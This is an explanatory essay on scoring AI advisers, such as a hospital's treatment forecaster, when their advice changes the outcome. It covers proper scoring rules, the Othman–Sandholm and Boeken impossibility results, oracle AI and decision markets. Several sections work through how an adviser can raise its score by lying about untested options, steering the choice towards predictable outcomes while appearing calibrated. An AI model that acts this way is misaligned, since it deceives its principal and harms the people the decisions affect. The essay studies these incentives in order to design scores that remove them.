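# How to score an AI adviser when its advice changes the outcome

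## How advisers are scored, and what it means for a label to be independent of the advice

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what happened. Meteorologists use scoring rules to compare weather models, economists use them to get honest opinions from experts, and AI developers use them to train language models. The theory dates from the 1950s and works well as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event. Advice is a forecast that somebody acts on, so it often affects the event.

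A hospital must choose between two treatments for a patient, A and B. An AI system reads the patient's records and reports how likely each treatment is to succeed. A doctor looks at the two numbers and gives one of the treatments. Some weeks later the hospital learns whether it worked, and the developer uses the result to grade the forecast and adjust the system. The AI system is the adviser, which reports forecasts or recommendations and earns a score on them. The hospital is the principal, which receives the advice, chooses the action and sets the scoring. The adviser could also be a human consultant on a fee, and the principal could be a firm choosing between two suppliers. Suppose that A would succeed with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.2, and that the adviser knows this.

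### Why honesty pays when the forecast changes nothing

If the hospital has already chosen A and only wants to know A's chances, the adviser reports a probability of success, f. The result, y, is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it does not. Under the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, the adviser loses (f − y)². Under the logarithmic score, which goes back to I. J. Good in 1952, it loses −log of the probability it gave to the result that occurred. Both are losses, so lower is better, and a minus sign turns either into a reward. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) warn in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the literature uses both conventions.

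An adviser that reports 0.6 loses 0.16 if A works and 0.36 if it fails, which averages out at 0.24. An adviser that talks A up to 0.9 loses only 0.01 if A works, but 0.81 if it fails, for an average of 0.33. The same sums for other reports, with natural logarithms in the last column, give:

| Reported chance that A works | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
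| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | infinite |

In both columns, the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the forecaster reports what it believes. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every possible belief, reporting that belief gives a better expected score than any other report. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard treatment, gives this definition. Shading the forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01, so a small side benefit could make the shading worthwhile.

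Many reasonable-looking scores fail the test. If the penalty is the distance between f and y, without squaring, the honest report of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.48 while a report of 1.0 has an average penalty of 0.40, so the adviser does better by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery class this linear score as improper "despite its intuitive appeal". Giving 1 for a correct yes-or-no answer and 0 otherwise has a different defect, since a forecast of 0.51 then scores as much as one of 0.99. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a paper on models that choose among listed options, predicts that this kind of reward will produce overconfident models.

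Strictly proper scores are already standard in AI training. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that forecasts real events and receives −(f − y)² as its reward. When the model failed to produce a readable probability, one version of the scheme gave it the maximum loss of 1. A softer version gave it a loss of 0.25, the same as a forecast of one half receives whatever the outcome.

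Strict propriety determines which report is best, but we can infer little from it about how training gets there. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five strictly proper scores as rewards for language models on questions drawn from resolved news events. In theory, all five give the same incentive. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and was best at telling events from non-events, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies). Training doesn't depend on whether a model has beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that minimising a strictly proper loss over enough data picks out the distribution that generated the data, and "honest" can mean a forecast that matches that distribution.

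### Unpredictability and error

Let p be the true probability of success. The expected Brier loss is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². Multiply it out and rearrange, and it becomes

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The term (f − p)² is the error, the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. It is zero for an honest and well-informed adviser. The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the outcome is and does not depend on f. It is largest for a coin flip, at 0.25, and falls to zero as the outcome becomes certain. Every strictly proper score splits this way into entropy (the unpredictability) and divergence (the error). For the logarithmic score, these are Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

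In the hospital, A has an entropy of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and B has an entropy of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. So a perfect forecast has a higher expected loss for a patient on A than for a patient on B. Even a rather bad forecast for B can have a lower expected loss than a perfect one for A. An adviser that put B's chances at 0.4, twice the true figure, would have an expected loss of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20.

None of this matters if the adviser can't affect p. The entropy is then constant, and the adviser can improve its score only by reducing the error. But the entropy does cause problems when comparing forecasters who answered different questions. Gneiting and Raftery caution that such comparisons confuse skill with "intrinsic predictability", because some places and seasons have weather that is easier to predict. Meteorologists try to correct for this with skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement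 over a reference forecast, but the usual skill scores are not proper even when they are based on a proper score.

When the adviser can influence which p applies, it can improve its expected score by steering towards a p with lower entropy. Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule doesn't remove this incentive. By a theorem in Gneiting and Raftery, a score is strictly proper only if the honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the true probabilities. Such a function can't be constant, so an honest adviser must expect a better score under some probabilities than under others. If the score is also symmetric, meaning that it treats all outcomes alike, the expected score on a yes-or-no question is lowest when both answers are equally likely and rises towards certainty in either direction. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, treats this as the root of the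 problem, because where forecasts affect outcomes, accuracy scores reward the forecaster for making outcomes more extreme.

Waghmare and Ziegel treat two scoring rules as equivalent if they differ only by a positive multiple and an added amount that depends only on the outcome. This equivalence, a second convenience of the classical theory, also fails when the advice affects the outcome. Suppose the hospital pays the adviser a bonus of 1 for every patient who recovers, on top of the Brier score. If the treatment is already fixed, the adviser can't influence the bonus, so its best report stays the same. If the report helps to choose the treatment, the bonus averages 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, and it can easily outweigh the rest of the score.

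### Labels and decision rules

We need two more terms to say exactly when the classical theory applies. A label is the observed result or judgement against which the principal scores a report. In the hospital example, it is whether the patient recovers. A decision rule is the principal's fixed method of turning reports into an action. The simplest is the max rule, which takes the action with the best reported prospects, so the hospital gives whichever treatment has the higher reported chance of success. Real doctors are less mechanical, but an adviser that can guess how they respond to its numbers faces much the same situation.

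Under the max rule, an honest report of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B leads to treatment A, and the label is a success with probability 0.6. A report that puts A below B leads to treatment B, and the probability of a success label drops to 0.2. The forecast for A is then never tested. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) name two properties one might want the adviser's forecasts to have. A set of forecasts is observationally correct if it is right about the actions the principal might take after hearing it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the others.

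An action-complete label would solve the problem by recording what would have happened under every action. For this patient, it would record whether A would have worked and whether B would have worked, but no hospital can observe both. Some principals can get such a label. An investor who buys one of two listed shares can look up both prices the next day, and if the purchase was too small to move the market, the pair of prices is an action-complete label. *Narrow Decision Models* includes both situations in a single project. Its training data are synthetic and include the right answer to each case, so the score can cover all the options at once. When a deployed system has routed a message to one department, the result shows only whether that department was right, "not which one would have been".

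A weaker property, action-neutrality, is often enough. A label is action-neutral if its probabilities do not change with what the adviser reports. It need not cover every action. The hospital could score the adviser on a blood marker that it measures at admission and that correlates with recovery. Or it could pick the treatment from a protocol and open the adviser's forecast afterwards. In both cases the adviser's report cannot influence the outcome it is scored on, so the Brier score works as Brier intended. But a forecast of the marker is only as useful as the marker, and a forecast that the doctor opens after choosing the treatment cannot help to choose it.

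### A clean label and a neutral label

Preventing an adviser from interfering with the grading is not enough to make a label safe. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a study of how to pay for free-text advice, distinguishes this safeguard from the condition that proper scoring needs.

In Della Penna's model, the principal draws up a public decision record, which contains the chosen action and the findings behind it and may use every adviser's report. The label for one adviser may depend on that record, on evidence from other advisers, on outside data such as audits, and on chance. Once these are fixed, the adviser's own report must have no further effect on the label, a condition Della Penna calls conditional influence-freedom. The hospital meets this condition if the examiner who judges the patient's recovery has not seen the forecast. The condition fails if the examiner reads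 "90% chance of success" in the file and then has to decide whether a borderline recovery counts. Della Penna measures such a failure by its leakage, the amount by which a report can shift its own label after the decision is fixed.

Action-neutrality, Della Penna's Assumption 1, is a stronger condition. It requires that the label's probabilities not depend on the report even when the decision is free to respond to it. In the hospital with the perfectly blinded examiner, the probability that the label is "success" is 0.6 under treatment A and 0.2 under treatment B, whatever the adviser wrote. The report has no direct path into the label. But it determines the treatment, which affects the label, so the adviser can still move the overall probability of success from 0.6 to 0.2 despite the blinding.

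The opposite fault can also occur on its own. If a protocol fixes the treatment in advance but the examiner reads the forecast, the adviser can influence its own grade but not the treatment. Blinding the examiner is then the right remedy, and randomising the treatment would not help.

Boeken and colleagues reach a parallel result using causal modelling. They consider cases where the outcome, given the action, does not depend on the forecast. A patient who hears a gloomy forecast and stops taking the pills would violate this condition. When the condition holds, a correct forecast for each action always exists, which is not guaranteed when a forecast can make itself wrong. They prove that the classical proper scores still do not, in general, elicit that correct forecast. They trace the missing assumption to a 1956 paper on scoring by John McCarthy, who was the first to state the idea of propriety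 clearly. McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event.

Under Assumption 1, the ordinary theory applies again. Della Penna shows that honest reporting is an equilibrium if the label is action-neutral, the score is strictly proper, and the adviser has no stake of its own in the decision. This means no adviser gains by reporting dishonestly while the others stay honest. The report must also contain a forecast of the label itself, so an adviser that the hospital scores on a blood marker has to forecast that marker.

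The same reasoning applies when the adviser only recommends a treatment. It scores 1 if that treatment would have worked for the patient. Naming A scores 0.6 on average and naming B scores 0.2, so the adviser names A whether or not the doctor will listen. But if the doctor gives B after the adviser recommends A, the hospital needs to know whether A would have worked to score the recommendation.

Assumption 1 routinely fails when the principal always follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen action, which is how most people would set up an adviser unless warned. Della Penna lists the known workarounds: randomised decisions, compensation schemes, proxies, self-consistent forecasts and zero-sum scores between advisers. The paper describes them all as interchangeable ways to construct an action-neutral or action-complete label. That description fits proxies well but compensation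 schemes less well, since these leave the observed result just as dependent on the report as before and change what the adviser stands to gain from it.

### Oracle AI

AI safety researchers came to the scoring problem by studying oracle AIs, systems that only answer questions. Oracles are appealing because a system with flawed goals has fewer ways to do harm if it cannot act in the world directly. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, reviewed methods for controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), by Armstrong and O'Rourke, explains that even with the best possible containment, an oracle still affects the world through its answers.

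The oracle's reward is therefore the thing to get right. A strictly proper score is the natural candidate because it seems to reward only accuracy, and Armstrong and O'Rourke use one. But the score also needs labels. They note that asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work produces a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment in the cases that determine the reward. Oesterheld and colleagues raise a more general problem. The theory of proper scores assumes that predictions don't influence events, which would be true of an oracle that nobody consults, but such an oracle would be useless.

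The most developed current version of the idea tries to meet the requirement during training instead. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that learns only from a fixed dataset, so that the effects of its released predictions never feed back as reward. Its training labels are action-neutral by construction, in the sense used above. In the proposal, the predictor may foresee the consequences of its own answers, but the design is meant to rule out any training pressure to prefer one consequence over another. The restriction is demanding for a working adviser. A hospital would break it by using the predictor to choose treatments, recording how the patients fared and selecting the next version by its score on those records, which is the obvious way to make an adviser learn from experience.

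## Why scoring fails when the advice is followed

Suppose the hospital does choose each treatment by the max rule. From here on, treatment A succeeds with probability 0.5 and treatment B with probability 0.25, instead of the earlier 0.6 and 0.2. The new numbers, which later papers reuse, come from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), in which the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm set out the decision problem formally. Scores now carry a minus sign, so higher is better and a perfect score is zero.

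### A lie that nobody checks

An honest adviser reports 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, so the doctor gives A. Whether or not A works, the forecast is off by 0.5, and the Brier score is −0.25. Now suppose the adviser reports 0.2 for A and stays honest about B. B has the higher number, so the doctor gives B. It works one time in four, which scores −(0.75)², and fails three times in four, which scores −(0.25)². The average is −0.1875, so the adviser scores better by lying. This lie also improves the logarithmic score. The last row of the table shows a different lie, which doesn't improve either score.

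| Report for A | Report for B | Treatment given | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | −0.250 | −0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | −0.188 | −0.562 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | B | −0.255 | −0.703 |

In the last row the adviser inflates its forecast for B. The hospital then tests that forecast on patients, and the error lowers the adviser's score. In the second row the false forecast is for A, which the patient never receives, so nobody finds out that it was false. Reporting 0.1 or 0.01 for A would have earned the same score.

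Checking the adviser's record doesn't reveal the problem. If 1,000 such patients all get B, about 250 recover, as the adviser forecast. The hospital sees a perfectly calibrated adviser with a better average score than an honest one could get. With honest advice, about 500 patients would have recovered.

The adviser in this story has no stake in B. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, extend Othman and Sandholm's results to randomised decision rules and to more than two outcomes, and they assume that the expert cares about the decision only as far as it affects the score. The score alone supplies the motive. Under the Brier score, the gain from steering is the gap between the two entropies, 0.25 − 0.1875 = 0.0625. More generally, if the better treatment works with probability a and the worse one with probability b, the gain is

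a(1 − a) − b(1 − b) = (a − b)(1 − a − b),

which is positive exactly when a + b is less than 1. So a hospital choosing between treatments that work 90% and 60% of the time is safe from this lie, because the better treatment is also the more predictable one. A hospital choosing between two long shots is not. The same dividing line applies to every symmetric strictly proper score, since an honest adviser's expected score then depends only on how far the probability lies from one half.

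When there are more treatments to choose from, the adviser scores best by steering towards the one with the most certain result, even if it almost never works. An honest forecast for a treatment with a 1% success rate has an expected Brier score of about −0.01. Hudson mentions the grimmest case, that dead people are much easier to predict than living ones.

### Honesty about every action

No score can fix this completely. Othman and Sandholm's Theorem 1 shows that if the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that each report leads to one definite action, no score makes honesty about all the actions strictly best.

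An example with two patients shows why. Treatment A works with probability 0.5 for both. Treatment B works with probability 0.25 for the first patient and 0.1 for the second. The honest reports are (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.1), and under the max rule the doctor gives A after either report. The score can be of any kind, including one that takes the whole report into account.

1. The report (0.5, 0.25) has the same expected score for both patients, because both get A and A has the same chance of working for both. Call this score x.
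2. The report (0.5, 0.1) also has the same expected score for both patients, for the same reason. Call it y.
3. If honesty is strictly best for the first patient, x must be greater than y.
4. If honesty is strictly best for the second patient, y must be greater than x.

The two can't both hold. The argument needs only two reports that lead to the same treatment, agree about that treatment and disagree about the other. Every deterministic rule has such a pair, because a rule with no pair leading to A would have to choose B for almost every report, and then many pairs would lead to B.

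Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, write down the expected score in a form that shows what has changed from the classical theory. For an adviser that believes P and reports Q, it is the sum, over all actions i and results o, of

Dᵢ(Q) × Pᵢ,ₒ × Sᵢ,ₒ(Q).

The first factor is the probability that the report leads to action i. The second is the probability the adviser assigns to result o if that action is taken, and the third is the score the adviser then receives. In the classical theory, the report affects only the score. Here it also affects the probability of each action, and if an action has zero probability, the adviser's beliefs about it drop out of the sum.

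Theorem 1 still leaves open scores under which honesty is one of several equally good reports, but that property alone is of little use. Chen and Kash point out that a score of zero for every report has it and gives the adviser no reason to be honest. A hospital might reasonably ask for something in between, where it gives the right treatment and has an honest forecast for that treatment, even if its forecasts for the other treatments are bad.

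Othman and Sandholm call a score of this kind quasi-strictly proper. It strictly rewards honesty about the action taken and never rewards lies about the others. Chen and Kash adjust the definition to allow for ties. For example, both treatments might work with probability 0.5 while the adviser reports 0.4 for one. The doctor then gives the other, which is just as good and has a correct forecast. The adjusted definition doesn't require a score to penalize this report.

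### Why an accuracy score fails the weaker test

The lie about A shows that the Brier and logarithmic scores are not quasi-strictly proper under the max rule. Two more of Othman and Sandholm's theorems explain why other accuracy scores fail too.

Let h(p) be an honest adviser's expected score when the doctor gives a treatment that works with probability p. For the Brier score, h(p) is −p(1 − p), the negative of the entropy. We can treat the score as depending only on the result and the forecast for the treatment given. Boeken and colleagues generalise another of Othman and Sandholm's theorems to show that when the doctor picks the treatment with the highest forecast chance of working, the other forecasts can affect a proper score only by changing which treatment the doctor picks.

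By Theorem 5, if the score is quasi-strictly proper under the max rule, h must rise with p. This means an honest adviser must expect to earn more when the best available treatment is more likely to work.

First, h can never decrease as the probability of success rises. Suppose the better treatment works with probability a and the worse one with probability b. The adviser can always get the worse treatment chosen by reporting b truthfully and giving the better treatment a probability below b. That earns h(b), while full honesty earns h(a). If h(b) were larger than h(a), the adviser would score higher by lying about the treatment not taken.

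Second, h can't be flat anywhere. When the alternative is nearly hopeless, the adviser can report almost any number for the good treatment and the doctor will still give it. Within that range, the report doesn't affect the decision, so the score has to be strictly proper in the ordinary sense. By the theorem of Gneiting and Raftery from the previous section, h is then strictly convex, so it curves upwards everywhere and has no flat stretches. Since h also never falls, it must always rise.

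Theorem 6 follows from Theorem 5. A symmetric score stays the same if we swap the names of success and failure. The swap turns a 25% chance of success into a 75% chance, so h(0.25) equals h(0.75) under any symmetric score. But Theorem 5 requires h(0.75) to be greater, so no symmetric score can be quasi-strictly proper under the max rule. With the Brier score, both values are −0.1875, and h is lowest at 0.5, which is treatment A's chance of success.

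A symmetric score doesn't take into account which result the hospital wants, so it can't pay more for a probable recovery than for an equally probable failure. Othman and Sandholm find an asymmetric score that works with the max rule by paying the adviser more when the treatment succeeds. Hudson explains that a principal might still want a symmetric score because it wouldn't have to specify how much it values every possible outcome. Specifying those values is easy when the only outcomes are recovery and no recovery, but specifying human values more generally is a famously difficult part of AI alignment.

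Chen and Kash show how to start from any strictly convex h and build a score that is quasi-strictly proper for a principal that takes the action with the highest h. One of their examples is a decision rule they call strange, which takes the action whose probability of success is farthest from 0.5. That action also has the highest h under the Brier score, so the Brier score would suit a hospital that wanted to give its patients the treatment with the most predictable outcome, whether that outcome is success or failure.

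### Forecasting each action separately

The hospital may not avoid the trouble by asking only whether this patient will recover, instead of asking about each treatment. Boeken and colleagues show that such a question may have no correct answer when the doctor responds to the answer given.

Their example is a forecast of Covid-19 cases. If the forecaster predicts many cases, the authorities impose restrictions and cases stay low, but if the forecaster predicts few, the authorities do nothing and cases climb. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, a later talk by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026), gives a version with numbers. The bad outcome has probability 0.8 if nobody intervenes and 0.25 if somebody does, and the intervention happens whenever the forecast is above 0.5. The true probability is therefore 0.25 after any forecast above 0.5 and 0.8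 after any forecast of 0.5 or less. Every possible forecast is wrong, so no scoring rule could reward a correct one.

The forecaster can avoid this difficulty by giving two separate forecasts, 0.8 without the intervention and 0.25 with it. Both are right whatever the authorities do next. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly projects temperatures for each of several emissions scenarios. One group of Covid forecasters instead limited its predictions to a period too short for new policies to have much effect.

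Boeken and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the exact condition under which someone who knows what influences what, but not how strongly, can be sure that separate forecasts will work. As in the previous section, the forecast must affect the outcome only through the action. If it can affect the outcome in any other way, at least one possible world fits the same causal diagram and has no correct set of forecasts. The proof constructs a world where the outcome follows a certain distribution unless the forecaster predicts that distribution, in which case it follows a different one. A patient who read the forecast and set out to defy it would behave like this. Another route doesn't always cause this problem, but the causal diagram alone is not enough to rule it out.

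In the hospital example, the adviser prefers an incorrect report even though a correct one exists. It reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, so the doctor gives B. This report is observationally correct, because 0.25 is the right number for the treatment given, but counterfactually incorrect, because 0.2 is the wrong number for A, which was not given. The forecasts themselves determine which treatment the doctor gives, and therefore which forecast the hospital can check. If the adviser had been honest, the doctor would have given A, and the hospital could have checked the forecast for A instead. Under a quasi-strictly proper score, every best report is observationally correct, and the fully correct report is among the best.

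In this example, the hospital at least gets an accurate forecast for the treatment it gives when the adviser is scored with the Brier score, but that depends on the max rule. Suppose instead that A is the hospital's default, and the doctor switches to B only if the forecast for B is at least 0.4 and the forecast for A is at most 0.4. An honest report leads to A and scores −0.25. To get B chosen, the adviser has to exaggerate B's chances. If it reports 0.4 for both, the doctor gives B, and the expected score is −(0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.4²) = −0.21. The adviser still scores better than it would with an honest report, even though both forecasts are wrong.

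Boeken and colleagues then add randomness by having the doctor ignore the forecasts with probability 1/3 and choose a treatment by coin toss. Otherwise, the doctor follows the rule above. Every treatment now has a chance of being tested, but reporting 0.4 for both treatments still scores higher than honesty, at about −0.22 compared with about −0.24. Some random testing is therefore not enough to reward honesty if the hospital keeps using the unadjusted Brier score.

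Their Theorem 2 generalises these cases to any score under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easy outcome can beat a perfect forecast of a hard one. The Brier score has this property, since −0.21 lies between −0.25, the perfect score for A, and −0.1875, the perfect score for B. So does any familiar strictly proper score. By the theorem, no such score is observationally proper across all the ways a principal might turn forecasts into actions. This holds even if we allow only deterministic decision mechanisms, or only mechanisms that give every action some chance, and even if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action.

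The proof uses a principal that takes the easy action only after hearing one particular wrong forecast for it, and takes the hard action otherwise. An honest adviser therefore always gets the hard action and scores worse than an adviser that gives the wrong forecast and gets the easy one. In the randomised version, the principal follows this rule half the time and otherwise picks at random, with only a small chance of picking the easy action.

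No hospital would adopt the rule in the proof, but a cautious one could easily have a rule like the 0.4 threshold, which makes the threshold more troubling. The two impossibility results also differ in scope. Othman and Sandholm show that every symmetric score fails under the max rule. Boeken and colleagues show that, for a given score, there is some decision mechanism under which it fails. Their theorem covers asymmetric scores too, so a score designed for the max rule may stop working if the doctor doesn't follow that rule.

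### Which assumptions the theorems need

All these results concern a single adviser and assume that the principal sees only the result of the action it took. An action-complete label would directly defeat the lie about A. The theorems differ in their other assumptions.

| Result | What it rules out | Further assumptions one could drop |
|---|---|---|
| Othman and Sandholm, Theorem 1 | Any score that makes honesty about every action strictly best | The principal chooses deterministically |
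| Othman and Sandholm, Theorems 5 and 6 | Any symmetric score that is quasi-strictly proper under the max rule | The score is symmetric; the principal follows the max rule |
| Boeken and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Any ordinary score that elicits correct forecasts for the actions taken, whatever the decision mechanism | The mechanism could be anything in a broad class; the score uses one forecast and one result, with no adjustment |

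Chen and Kash prove that a strictly proper score exists whenever the principal's decision rule has full support, meaning that every action always has some chance of being taken. The score has to account for those chances, which the coin-tossing hospital failed to do. If a hospital randomises between two treatments but never gives a third, the two-patient argument applies again, because the adviser can change its forecast for the third treatment without affecting anything the hospital will observe. Chen and Kash leave one odd case open, in which some action has no chance of being taken but any change in its forecast shifts the probabilities of the others.

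Dropping symmetry means using the score to tell the adviser which outcomes the principal wants. Theorem 6 then no longer applies, but Theorem 5 still does. The honest adviser's expected score must still rise with the best treatment's chance of success, so under the max rule, a quasi-strictly proper score for a single adviser always gives the adviser some interest in the result.

The first step in the proof of Theorem 5 relies on the adviser keeping whatever it gains when the doctor switches to an easier treatment. That step fails if there are two advisers and the hospital pays each only for beating the other, because an easier treatment then helps both equally and neither gains from the switch. Hudson builds on this to get quasi-strict propriety from symmetric scores.

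Given Theorem 2, a principal can either commit to one known decision rule and fit the score to it, or keep an ordinary score and correct it for how likely each action was or how hard the outcome was to predict. Correcting for difficulty directly addresses the source of the adviser's gain, which in the hospital was the 0.0625 difference in entropy between A and B. But the hospital doesn't know the entropies in advance. It has to estimate them from the results of multiple patients who received the same treatment after the same kind of forecast.

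## Randomising the decision: decision markets

A principal can correct a score for how likely each action was only if every action had some chance of being chosen. Researchers worked out this correction to fix a problem with decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. A decision market is a set of markets, one for each action, in which traders forecast that action's outcome. The principal reads the final prices and chooses an action. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind power. The company opens one market on whether solar would make a profit and another on whether wind would.

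Each trader replaces the current forecast with a new one. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Under the Brier score, a trader who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.16 if the action succeeds and loses 0.24 if it fails. The intermediate scores cancel, so the principal's total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade. In an ordinary prediction market, where nobody acts on the forecast, someone making a single trade does best by moving the forecast to the probability they believe, because they can't change the score of the forecast they replaced.

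A company that invests in wind never learns how solar would have done. Hanson suggested voiding the market for any action the principal doesn't take, so that its traders neither gain nor lose.

### When the top price wins

Suppose the principal always takes the action with the highest price. Othman and Sandholm imagine a market where action X's chance of success is priced at 0.8 and action Y's at 0.2. A new trader agrees about X but believes Y's chance is 0.75. If the trader honestly raised Y's price to 0.75, X would still have the highest price, so the principal would take X, void the market in Y and pay the trader nothing.

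The trader does better by raising Y to 0.81. The principal then takes Y, and the trader has replaced a forecast that was off by 0.55 with one that is off by 0.06. Under the Brier score, the expected gain is 0.55² − 0.06², or about 0.30. Othman and Sandholm give 0.15, which is the same gain on a scale half that size. The principal gets a 0.75 chance of success instead of 0.8.

Later traders with the same beliefs have no reason to correct the price. As Chen and Kash point out, moving Y back to 0.75 would return the decision to X, whose price was already right, so the correction earns nothing. The only profitable trade left is to lower Y to just above 0.8, which earns about 0.001 and keeps Y's price above X's. If somebody does return the decision to X, the principal voids the market in Y and the manipulator loses nothing.

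The asymmetric score that Othman and Sandholm designed for the max rule doesn't help here. It amounts to the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success. The bonus changes a single adviser's incentives, but a trader's reward is their own score minus the score of the forecast they replaced, so the bonus cancels out.

It is just as hard for a trader to profit from honestly reporting bad news about an action. Suppose the market puts solar's chance of profit at 2/3 and wind's at 2/5, and a trader believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader says so, the company invests in wind and voids the solar market. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the trader expects to profit from having forecast that solar would probably fail. Chen and colleagues calculate an expected gain of 2/9 under their version of the quadratic score.

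Chen and Kash note that a trader who trusts the market to reach the right prices in the end has no reason to manipulate them, but the last trader can't rely on anyone else to correct them. They also show that adding randomness is not enough by itself, using a principal that takes each action with a probability proportional to its price, and a score that makes honesty strictly best for a single adviser facing that principal. In a market that uses this rule and score, with prices of 0.8 and 0.7, a trader who believes those prices are right does best to change both to 0.75. The trader gains only 0.005, but the principal can no longer see which action is better, and the next trader with the same beliefs does best to leave the prices alone. Chen and Kash left open whether any randomised rule and score would work in a market.

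### Dividing by the chance of the action

Later in 2011, Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found a simple construction that does. In the hospital, it works like this:

1. The adviser reports a chance of success for each treatment.
2. The hospital turns the report into odds, say 95% for the treatment with the higher forecast and 5% for the other, and draws the treatment at random.
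3. It observes the result and calculates the ordinary Brier score for the treatment it gave.
4. It divides that score by the probability that it had assigned to that treatment.

The division cancels the effect of the adviser's influence over the decision on its expected score. If the hospital gives a treatment with probability d, the score for that treatment counts with probability d and is 1/d times as large, so on average it counts once. The adviser's expected total is the sum of its expected Brier scores for A and for B, as if the hospital could test both treatments on the same patient. If A's true chance is 0.5 and B's is 0.25, the three reports from the previous section score as follows.

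| Report for A | Report for B | Treatment given 95% of the time | A's part | B's part | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | −0.250 | −0.188 | −0.438 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | −0.340 | −0.188 | −0.528 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | B | −0.250 | −0.255 | −0.505 |

An honest adviser's total is −0.4375 whatever the decision. The lie about A used to raise the adviser's total by 0.0625, but now lowers it by 0.09. The lie still gets B chosen 95% of the time, but that no longer benefits the adviser. In the other 5%, the hospital tests the false forecast for A and counts the error twenty times.

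Randomising means that fewer patients recover. When the hospital gives B 5% of the time, the average chance of recovery falls from 0.5 to 0.4875, which means 12 or 13 fewer recoveries per thousand patients. The steering adviser in the previous section led to 250 fewer per thousand.

The construction works for any decision rule with full support. In a market, the principal divides each trader's net payment in the same way, so on average neither the trader's score nor the score of the forecast they replaced depends on which action is chosen. Traders don't have to know the odds. Chen and colleagues note that the principal can look at the final forecasts and then choose any odds, as long as traders believe that every action will get some chance.

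They compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the mark by that chance.

The guarantee covers one trade at a time. A trader who can trade twice may still profit by misleading the others first and correcting them later, as in ordinary prediction markets. Theorists have shown that prices in prediction markets eventually reflect all traders' information under certain conditions. Chen and colleagues extend this result to decision markets where a trader's information about one action gives no information about the others, and they leave the remaining cases open.

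### Why every action needs a chance

Full support is also necessary, as in the earlier example of the two patients. Suppose B has no chance of being chosen at some set of final prices. Two traders who disagree only about B then expect the same score from any given report, so the same report is best for both, even though their honest reports would differ.

The proof applies to markets, where someone else may set the final prices, so honesty has to be best whatever those prices are. A single adviser sets the final forecast alone, which leaves room for an exception that Chen and Kash had not settled. For example, their rule chooses treatments in proportion to their forecasts, so a treatment with a forecast of exactly zero is never chosen, but one with a forecast of 0.001 can be. Chen and colleagues later proved that in every exception, any report that rules out an action is arbitrarily close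 to another that gives every action a chance, so they doubt that the exception has any practical use.

### The price of a small chance

The hospital wants to give B as rarely as possible, but the multiplier grows as B becomes rarer. If the hospital gives B 5% of the time, it multiplies the score for B by 20. An honest adviser then scores −11.25 if B works and −1.25 if it fails, compared with −0.26 for a patient on A.

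These swings make it slow to tell an honest adviser from a dishonest one. Suppose one adviser reports 0.5 for A, another reports 0.2, and the hospital compares their average scores on separate groups of patients. The expected difference is 0.09, but each group needs about 2,700 patients for that difference to be twice its standard error. If the hospital always gave A, whatever the advisers said, about 45 per group would be enough. The theory also assumes that the adviser cares only about its average score. A risk-averse adviser would move its forecast for B towards 0.5 to make its worst possible score less bad.

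Chen and colleagues describe the general form of strictly proper decision markets. In all of them, the score varies inversely with the chance that the action is chosen, so a different formula can't avoid the trade-off. If the decision rule lets that chance come arbitrarily close to zero, the principal's worst-case loss has no limit.

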